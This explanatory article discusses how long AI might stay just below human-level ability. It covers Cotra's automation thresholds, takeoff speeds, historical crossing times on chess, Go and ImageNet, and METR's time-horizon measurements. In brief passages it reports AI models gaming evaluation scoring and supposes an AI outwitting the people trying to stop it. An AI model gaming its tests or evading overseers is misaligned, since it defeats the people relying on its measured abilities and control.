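# The cognitive ditch: how long machines might stay just below human-level intelligence, and whether that period is stable

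## What is the cognitive ditch?

The cognitive ditch is the period in which machine intelligence is close to human level but has not yet reached it. A plainer name is the near-human period. The phrase "cognitive ditch" is rare, and its origin is untraced. Researchers discuss this period under other headings, mostly in debates about how fast AI will improve once it nears human ability. How long the period will last and whether it is stable matter to anyone who plans around AI. The answers depend on how one defines its beginning and end, and on what one means by "stable".

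### Entry and exit

The cognitive ditch begins when machines come close to human ability across cognitive work and ends when they match it. Human-level AI here means AI that does cognitive work as well as people do, though this definition doesn't specify which people or what work.

"Close" is the vaguer of the two conditions. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, explains why a small gap in ability can produce a large gap in results. Any complex task breaks down into layers of smaller subtasks. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as a better programmer's, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. The factor grows with more layers of planning. A machine could therefore be a little worse than a person at every step and useless at the whole job. An observer who tested it on steps would date the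 start of the near-human period much earlier than one who tested it on whole jobs.

In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a more exact set of thresholds. They are based on a thought experiment about how much a sector of the economy would produce without any people. Y(H, M) is the sector's output with both people and machines at work, Y(0, M) is its output without the people, and Y(H, 0) is its output without the machines.

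- Adequacy: Y(0, M) > 0. The machines can just barely keep the sector going alone.
- Parity: Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0). Losing the machines would now do more damage than losing the people.
- Supremacy: Y(0, M) > Y(H, M). Output would rise if the people left.

Farming shows why we have to consider both removing the machines and removing the people. Cotra reckons that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. Without people, they would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. Farm machinery therefore has not reached adequacy, even though it adds so much to yields.

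In each sector, adequacy can roughly mark the start of the near-human period and parity its end. The match is imperfect because a machine workforce that barely functions is hardly "close" to human ability in the ordinary sense, and at Cotra's parity people would still do many subtasks better than the machines. Her milestone for the "full automation" of AI research is somewhat beyond parity: the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary.

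AI may also cross the entry edge without anyone noticing. No company would hand its research over to AI agents when they could only just manage it, so nobody would test whether they could. Cotra thought that agents left alone with AI research in 2026 would probably get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, but she would not be totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

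### Which people, and which tasks

The models of 2025 and early 2026 show how much the start and end of the near-human period depend on the standard used. By the standard of the average worker, the period was over by March 2025. That month, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) classed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as "human-competitive". This is the lowest of his grades for general-purpose AI, and it covers systems that perform a broad range of tasks at the level of an average human and sometimes above it.

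Measured against experts, AI left the ditch later, if it has left at all. OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped make, tests AI on realistic job tasks from a wide range of occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the test, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet the measured effects of AI on the economy remained muted, and Epoch AI considers the test a flawed guide to job automation. An expert's job includes much that a set of well-specified tasks leaves out, so AI can match experts on the tasks and in the job at different times.

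The strictest standard is Aguirre's "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He points out that no human being meets this standard; only a large collection of top experts would. A model that matched the average office worker could still be far from the ditch's entry edge by this measure. *What to do if you take AGI seriously* notes that some forecasters also require a robot body. That adds every physical task a person can do.

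The date of the exit edge depends heavily on how human-level AI is defined. Suppose that machines match people at each task on a different date. If human-level AI means parity on most tasks, the exit edge falls around the median of those dates. If it means parity on every task, the edge falls on the last date, and one difficult task can delay it for years. Cotra's rough estimate is that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

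People who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree about whether the period has ended. In January 2026 Cotra, again in Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim by the policy writer Dean Ball that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves open how autonomous a system must be, how much work counts as "most", and whether the system must be able to replace people or only do better than them on isolated tasks.

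### The later passage to superintelligence

The near-human period ends when what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "takeoff" begins. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* lists his three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In his model, a system first passes the human level. At some point it reaches the "crossover", after which most of the input to its further improvement comes from the system itself. It then equals the whole of human civilisation, and finally reaches what he calls strong superintelligence.

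As the economist Robin Hanson quotes him on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom defines the "human baseline" as the effective intellectual capability of a representative adult who has access to the information sources and technological aids currently available in developed countries. The baseline therefore depends on which year "currently" refers to. An adult with the aids of 2014 had a search engine and a spreadsheet, while an adult with the aids of 2026 has AI models. Machines reach a baseline fixed at 2014 sooner than one that is updated over time, because each better model also makes the assisted adult more capable and so raises the level machines must reach to leave the ditch.

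Many writers still consider "human-level" a poor marker. Aguirre argues that no single human level exists, because people differ so much in their ability at any kind of cognitive work. Intelligence also has many dimensions, Aguirre adds, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, so an AI will be far above people in some respects while still well below them in others. This unevenness is already familiar. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail at elementary-school problems.

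The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) raises a different objection in *Human ≠ AGI*. He argues that "human-level AI" and "AGI" should not be used interchangeably, as many authors use them, because humans are not general intelligences. On his view, a machine could match people completely and still lack generality. If he is right, we could not infer how much further machines could improve from the fact that they had left the near-human period. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubts that the marker is needed, because an AI could take off without ever becoming generally intelligent if it were extremely good in one area critical to civilisation, such as warfare or financial trading, and could outwit the people who tried to stop it.

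These complaints are valid, and they rule out any single date for "human level". But the near-human period is still meaningful if one first names a standard. For example, one can ask how long machines will spend between adequacy and parity in AI research, or between the level of the average lawyer and that of the best.

Writers often treat the near-human period and takeoff as the same thing, understandably. Some measure takeoff by the growth of the world economy, which could begin to accelerate well before machines match people. If parity means matching people at every task, it may also nearly coincide with superintelligence, because machines could be far ahead at most tasks by the time they catch up on the last few. Aguirre treats "full" AGI as a synonym for superhuman general-purpose AI. And the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI, could start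 before parity and continue past it. Cotra expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within about a year, so quickly that the boundary would hardly matter to someone living through it.

The distinction between the periods before and after parity matters for forecasting because their lengths can be quite different. Machines might stay just below human ability for thirty years and then far surpass it in one, or they might reach parity quickly and improve more slowly afterward. Second Thoughts considers the period just after parity, when AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, and expects it to last for years if not decades. It gives two reasons: AI research needs expensive computing hardware as well as clever researchers, and each further gain in intelligence may be harder to obtain. Neither reason helps much in estimating how long the approach to parity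 takes. Takeoff theorists have long disagreed about that approach, and in particular about whether the world will see systems nearly as good as AGI, in every respect that matters strategically, before it sees AGI. Those who think it will not expect the near-human period to last almost no time.

### Two senses of "unstable"

Claims that the near-human period is unstable can mean that a small push would end it, as with a pencil balanced on its point. They can also mean that upheaval is likely during the period, as in a country prone to coups and riots, which can stay that way for fifty years.

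If the period is unstable in the pencil's sense, it is transient, because forces such as investment, competition between developers or the research feedback loop push capability beyond the near-human range. If it is unstable in the country's sense, it is hazardous, because machines almost as capable as people, or people's reactions to them, make serious harm likely while it lasts. Evidence for transience concerns rates of progress and the obstacles to it, while evidence for hazard concerns accidents, misuse, conflict and loss of control.

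In chess, the period when people and computers were well matched ended without harming anyone. Computers went on to surpass people, and Cotra observes that unaided computers now crush teams of a person and a computer when the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar. Chess is a sheltered case, though, because a chess program can only play chess.

The computer scientist Peter Denning expects machines to stay below human level permanently and to be dangerous throughout. In his book *Turing's Mistake*, he argues that they will never reach human-level thought because so much of what people know is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words or symbols and so cannot pass it to a computer. An RTVI report on the book gives his example of Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense down as a database. Cyc collected 25 million entries over forty years, and Denning judges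 that even this would not make a program as smart as an expert. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will never be able to think like a human* reports that he sees the main threat in networks of machines of low intelligence that act powerfully and unpredictably, with no regard for human values or context. Expert-level scores on tests like GDPval cast some doubt on his claim that machines will never reach human level, but his position is coherent.

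The cognitive ditch can be dangerous just because people believe it will be short. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the possibility of imminent superintelligence "highly destabilizing" because its development threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it. He acknowledges that the major laboratories may be wrong to expect it soon. But a government that believed them would have the same motive to act against a rival even if they were wrong and capability stalled for decades.

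The length of a hazardous period can raise or lower the total danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 6% over three years and about 45% over thirty, which favours crossing the ditch quickly if the yearly risk stays constant and the period afterwards is safer. Second Thoughts gives a reason to doubt that the risk would stay constant, at least just after parity, because people would get practice in managing systems at that level and would see failures serious enough to prompt action but, with luck, still recoverable. If practice reduces the yearly risk fast enough, extra time lowers the later danger by more than it adds in the meantime.

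## How long have machines taken to cross the human range on single tasks?

A well-known argument for a short near-human period starts from how alike people are. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that people deal only with other people, so they see the scale of intelligence as running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky draws a much longer scale, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and room for far greater minds to the right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain structures, and he supposes that only minor genetic tweaks separate them. When he showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

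The essay is about how much room lies above Einstein and gives no speeds, but others have inferred from it that AI would cross the human range quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander gives example dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, a naive forecaster might expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

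Alexander had found this convincing, and the board game Go seemed to support it. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Then Alexander read work by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence about AI progress. She had found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and that other fields looked similar. If people, considered as machines, are nearly identical, it is unclear why real machines needed decades to get from the level of the worst to that of the best.

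### Why similar brains perform so differently

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace says she thinks it is a mistake to infer from the similarity of human brains that machines will cross the human range quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow car may have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon because the good design already exists. Someone who has just built a first car that can crawl has no such design to work from. Much of the variation in human intelligence may likewise come from harmful mutations, which keep arising while natural selection keeps removing them. If so, people would vary widely in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better mind.

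Grace adds that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago and did not then quickly surpass living humans. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed that this is an important difference, and said her point was that similar structure is not enough.

Alexander finds the mutation explanation unsatisfying, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He considers whether people play chess with mental hardware built for something else. A child whose powerful gaming computer is locked to run only Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be painfully slow. People might play chess in the same roundabout way, and those who can use a little more of the brain's real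 power would play far better. Driving doesn't fit this explanation well, because evolution did equip people to recognise objects and move around them, yet when he wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

Machines may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, with the average falling in the human range. Alexander thinks this happens but finds it odd that the average would fall there so often. The remaining possibility is that the human range is enormous. He finds this shocking but can't think of another explanation that fits the data as well. He invents a scale on which a chimpanzee scores 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach 20 would need another 45 to reach 200 at the same pace.

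Grace's argument is the strongest of these, but it shows only that similar brains don't guarantee a quick crossing. It gives no reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts this limit and says that human variation by itself supports hardly any conclusion about the pace of AI. It does offer signs that the range of performance is wide. For example, William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. But that difference may reflect training or temperament as much as intelligence. Records of what machines have done are better evidence of how long the crossing takes.

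### The measured crossing times

The human range on a task runs from a beginner or untrained person to the best in the world. The crossing time is how long machines took to get from the bottom of that range to the top, starting when the first machine reached the bottom. DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed people at chess after some hours of playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion of the question, doesn't count this as a fast crossing, because chess programs had reached a weak human level decades earlier. The crossing time includes the years people spent inventing AlphaZero's method as well as the hours it took to train.

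AI Impacts has dated both ends for a handful of tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956, at latest 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft (video game) | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |
| Diabetic eye disease, from just below expert level | 1996 | 2016 | 10 or 20 years |
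| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The dates vary a good deal in quality. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points. A beginner rates around 800, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The starting date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives a machine a rating of about 800 in 1957 and cites no source. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The end date is firmer. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902, when the best human, Garry Kasparov, had 2,851. Measured from 1957, the crossing took 49 years. It took 40 if it ended in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, though winning one match doesn't prove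 a higher rating.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they didn't play in tournaments. The guesses suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The paper dates the top of the human range to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's highest-ranked player. Programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating champions in well under two years. Alexander's original impression of Go was therefore badly wrong for the whole range, though correct for this last stretch.

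The dates for draughts are less certain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956, and the evidence that it played at beginner level includes the fact that IBM's share price reportedly rose. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook took the title without ever defeating him.

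*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) puts the end of the crossing at the point when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings, which is slightly below the top of the human range. The comparison with people also depends on how quickly the rules allow the program to issue commands. The starting date is an impression from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

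Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs, is the one medical case. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, but the dates she reports are twenty years apart, with the first algorithm in 1996 and a Google system on a par with eye specialists in 2016. The first algorithm caught 88% of cases, compared with an average of 82% for specialists, but it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with their 95%. Machines therefore started near expert level and spent at least a decade just below it, whereas in Go that final stretch took less time than the climb from novice level.

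Machines crossed the measured human range unusually fast on ImageNet, where the task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained human level on five people, the researchers and some friends, whose median error rate was 19%. The upper mark is the 5.1% error rate of a single annotator who had practised the categories. The best machine error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012, already better than the untrained group, to 4.5% in 2015. Nobody competes at sorting ImageNet photographs, so the best person might do much better than that annotator, and the full human range could span more than three years of progress.

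Four of the six tasks are games. People choose competitive games partly because practice improves play so much, which leaves a wide gap between beginners and champions. In a comment on Grace's earlier post *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), a reader pointed out that the best chess players might be much better trained than everyone else but not much more intelligent. If so, the decades in the table overstate the distance between an average mind and an excellent one given equal training. Grace allowed that board games could all be exceptions. She also listed tasks on which machines crossed the human range in years rather than decades, such as arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks, but thought these particularly easy or narrow.

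Other tasks are hard to time. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that researchers often test machines only against experts, which leaves no record of when the machines passed beginners.

### Width divided by pace

A simple relation separates the two things that people in this debate tend to run together:

T = W / v

The crossing time is T = W / v, where W is the width of the human range and v is the average progress per year, in the same units as W. In chess, for example, an average player rates about 1,500 and a world champion about 2,800, so W is 1,300 points. If programs gain 50 points a year, T = 1,300 / 50 = 26 years.

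The historical figures give a similar result. Ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, a gain of 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. At that pace, gaining the 1,300 points would take 30 years. The pace varied, though. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the yearly list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which begins in 1984 with a program rated 1,631. Combined with Moravec's 1957 figure, that rating implies a gain of about 31 points a year until 1984 and about 58 a year from then until 2006. Crossing the full human range, from 800 to Carlsen's 2,882, would take 67 years at the slower pace and 36 at the faster one.

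The choice of endpoints matters just as much. From 2,400, the rating of a strong master, to 2,850 is only 450 points, or about eight years at the faster pace. A stretch like this is more relevant than the 49-year figure to how long AI will take to go from a competent professional to the best in the world. The top of the human range can also rise as people learn from machines. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and suggest that AI has arguably improved human play.

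Chess programs improved at roughly the same rate before and after they passed the best humans. The top program's rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, about 47 points a year.

Yudkowsky's argument is about W, which he measures as distance in brain design. To get a crossing time from it, we would need v in the same units, meaning how much of that distance engineers cover in a year, and nobody has measured this. The ratings give both numbers, but only for a narrow skill. It's quite possible that both W and v are tiny in design terms.

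General AI could also have a different v. In the 2015 post, Grace reports that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points with each doubling of hardware. She very roughly estimates that people gain about 300 points with each doubling in brain size, based on the correlation between brain size and intelligence and a guess about how intelligence affects chess. At these rates, a chess program would need 35 to 69 doublings to cross the full human range through hardware alone. A system that scaled like a brain would need about seven, which would take 14 years if hardware doubled every two years. Grace calls each correlation she uses problematic, so the estimate is weak evidence, but it shows how a different kind of machine could cross the range several times faster than chess programs, which took half a century.

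Hardware doesn't always help, however. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs could use it to look further ahead. Go programs needed better methods, which don't arrive at a steady, predictable rate.

Grace also considers combinations of many narrow skills. Each skill crosses its own human range gradually and at its own time, so general performance probably wouldn't change much faster than the single skills do. This suggests that the near-human period as a whole would last at least as long as a typical skill takes to cross its range, unless one method improves all the skills together.

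### When the human stopped helping

Alexander notes that for years after Deep Blue's win at chess, a person and a program working together could do better than either alone, because people still played some parts of the game better, including strategies aimed at the machines' weaknesses. This period lasted roughly from 1997 until the mid-2010s.

Teams of grandmasters and chess programs lost their advantage over programs alone because the human contribution began to weaken their play. The program could have used the time a grandmaster spent on a position to search deeper, and overruling the program came to hurt more often than it helped. As Cotra observed, unaided programs now easily beat the teams.

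The near-human period in chess has at least three possible end dates. A computer won a match against the world champion in 1997, a program had the highest rating in 2006, and human help stopped being useful nearly two decades after the 1997 match. The last date is the one that matters for anyone whose job is to work alongside a machine.

### A benchmark crossed in months

Machines have improved much faster on recent tests than they did at chess. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Human test-takers reportedly averaged 60%. The best reported AI score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to more than 70% in February 2026, so machines went from almost nothing to better than the average person in nine months, while a comparable improvement took chess programs decades.

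The comparison makes the machines look better than they are. A 60% average is a single point, and without the spread of individual scores there is no W to divide by. The puzzles were also picked because machines were bad at them, so the first scores were almost bound to be low. Once developers know what a test looks like, they can train on similar puzzles and tune their systems to it. A chess rating is harder to earn this way, since it comes from games against opponents who adapt and have good reason to look for weaknesses.

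In image recognition, machines passed the trained annotator on ImageNet in 2015. Yet MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* later reported that people still outperformed object recognition models in real applications, even though the models did well on the standard datasets, including some that researchers had built to be difficult. It attributes this partly to the lack of any measure of how hard an image is for people. On a dataset with many easy pictures, machines will score at human level while they still fail on the hard ones. Crossing the human range on a benchmark in months is therefore good evidence that v is high on that benchmark, but much weaker evidence about the skill, and weaker still about a whole job.

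### What language models did to the argument

Language models are the first machines that can be even roughly compared with the village idiot and Einstein, because they attempt nearly everything people do with words. For several years, they have been able to hold a conversation and pass school exams while remaining far below Einstein's level, which is not what many readers of Yudkowsky's diagram expected.

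In 2025 someone on X wrote that the chart's "tiny gap" was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". One reader thought he was conceding too much, since the 2008 essay was about the room above human intelligence and didn't forecast how long machines would take. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

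He conceded little more than that. He said the stretch was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also thought that models had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, in which case the period had only just begun. Five years would be a tenth of the chess figure. His critics answer that a few years is still far longer than people in his circle used to suggest, some of whom had talked of days, weeks or months. Both sides can be right, because people who had expected an overnight change meant something different by "fast" than people who had expected a repeat of chess.

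People disagree about why the crossing took years. One explanation is that language models learn by imitating human writing. The internet has a great many examples of ordinary thinking, so models quickly reached roughly the human level, but it has far fewer examples of brilliant thinking, so developers had to find each further improvement themselves. Another is that the models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge, and that adding knowledge improves performance more slowly than adding intelligence would. If either explanation is right, the slow crossing is specific to this kind of AI, and a machine that learned more as people do might still cross the range of human intelligence very quickly.

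Others see no slowdown to explain. Measured performance, including the length of task that models can complete, has risen fairly smoothly as developers have added computing power, with no obvious change of slope near the human level. Chess programs also passed the best players without much change in their rate of improvement. The imitation account is harder to defend, because it depends on a quality of intelligence that existing measures don't capture and that its supporters haven't yet said how to measure.

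## Have today's systems entered the period, or already left it?

By late 2026, AI systems were past human level on some tasks and well short of it on others that look no harder. This uneven capability, often called "jagged intelligence", makes it hard to tell when the near-human period starts or ends, because the same system can seem to have only just come close to human ability on one test and to have passed it long ago on another.

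### Why machine ability is so uneven

People who have one skill often have similar ones, so we can use an exam to judge skills it doesn't test. Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that this inference fails for language models. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on these than on the original problems.

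Exams written for people are also designed for candidates who haven't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on a set of programming problems published before its training data cutoff in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. A high score on the bar exam may therefore be weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a law graduate's.

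Developers can fix any one of these failures, and often do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that the failures have a common cause, a missing training signal. Models learn mostly from text, images and other traces of human behaviour, which show what people did but leave out much of the thinking behind it, such as noticing that a plan is failing. The paper calls the missing functions "cognitive dark matter" because we infer them from their effects, as astronomers do with dark matter. These functions include metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), flexibility, lifelong learning, emotional intelligence and forming new explanations for puzzling observations.

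The paper's main example is a small programming job. Mineault and his co-authors asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten times each, for a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move. The models could write code for a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might struggle with. None could do the whole job reliably, most often because the chess positions were invalid. In longer sessions, Anthropic's coding agent had access to a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it stuck with its failing approach despite repeated feedback. These models were no longer new when the paper appeared in August 2026, and the researchers concede that later ones may do the job reliably.

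Mineault and colleagues also sorted the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for three models. Nearly all tested functions on which AI had made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning, and very few tested the functions on the "dark" list. One exception was ARC-AGI-2, a test of flexibility on which machines overtook the average person within nine months. That fits the idea that developers improve what they can measure, but also suggests that other gaps could close quickly once someone builds a test for them.

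The proposed cause is still a hypothesis. Small studies have improved models by training them on recordings of brain activity, but nobody has tried this at scale for the missing functions. The paper suggests about 500 hours of data from people as a first milestone. It also acknowledges that ordinary AI research may smooth out the unevenness before neuroscience can help.

### How METR measures a time horizon

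METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the best-known attempt to place machines on a human scale. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

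1. METR assembles well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates instead.
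3. It gives the model tools so that it can work as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.
4. It fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

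A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary among tasks of similar length, even within one field. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

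GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The rise from four minutes to 16 hours is 240-fold, or nearly eight doublings in about three years.

Not every doubling represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost three of the eight doublings since GPT-4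 fall within that two-to-30-minute range. The other five, from half an hour to 16 hours, are better evidence of progress.

### What the 80% horizon adds

Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs more than a 50% chance of success. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons of leading models shrink to about a fifth of their length at 50%. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time therefore reaches 80% only on tasks of about three hours.

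The ratio between the two horizons also gives a clue to how models fail. Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of completing the task is then p^n, which falls at a constant rate as the task gets longer. The 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Mineault and colleagues found ratios close to this for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From GPT-4 to Mythos the ratio was about 0.2, which means that success falls more slowly on long tasks than it would with a constant error rate. They suspect that the extra training developers now give models after the first stage has taught the models to recover from some mistakes.

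For the people METR hired, the ratio was only 0.04. This low ratio reflects two things: people fail more often on tasks that are short relative to their own 50% horizon, and their success declines much more slowly as tasks get longer. The percentages below follow from the curves Mineault and colleagues fitted.

| Task length | Constant error rate | Models since GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
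| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 17% | 32% |
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 4% | 20% |

Mineault and colleagues see the difference between the last two columns as a cognitive gap that hasn't narrowed since GPT-4. The models' horizons became 240 times longer, but the shape of their curve stayed the same. The researchers think developers have reduced the error rate at each step without giving models the human ability to notice trouble and change course.

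That explanation is plausible, but the curves don't prove it. If a set of tasks includes some that a model always solves and some that it never solves, average success will fall slowly with length even if the model can't recover from mistakes. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks partly fit this pattern. The human curve is also weak evidence, because it rests on two approximate figures. METR's contractors completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and about 20% of the 16-hour tasks.

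Those two figures make it harder to say where human level lies on METR's scale. Taken literally, they put o3 ahead of the contractors in 2025 and Mythos well ahead of them on 16-hour tasks. But the contractors were new to each problem and worked under time pressure. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and an employee who already knows the project could do much better. A model can therefore outperform the contractors and still be worse than the employee it would replace.

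### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the tasks in the original study took people between one second and 16 hours. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where the curve crosses 50%, and the estimate depends increasingly on the curve's assumed shape. When METR added Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

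Small technical changes had already affected the estimates before then. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. METR said that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which shows how wide those margins were. Just over a month later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

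Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but to time each one, METR needs someone to work on it for days or weeks. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, with estimated human completion times, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

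Adding longer tasks to METR's test set doesn't make it realistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human comparison group is small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are artificial in many ways. A computer scores all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

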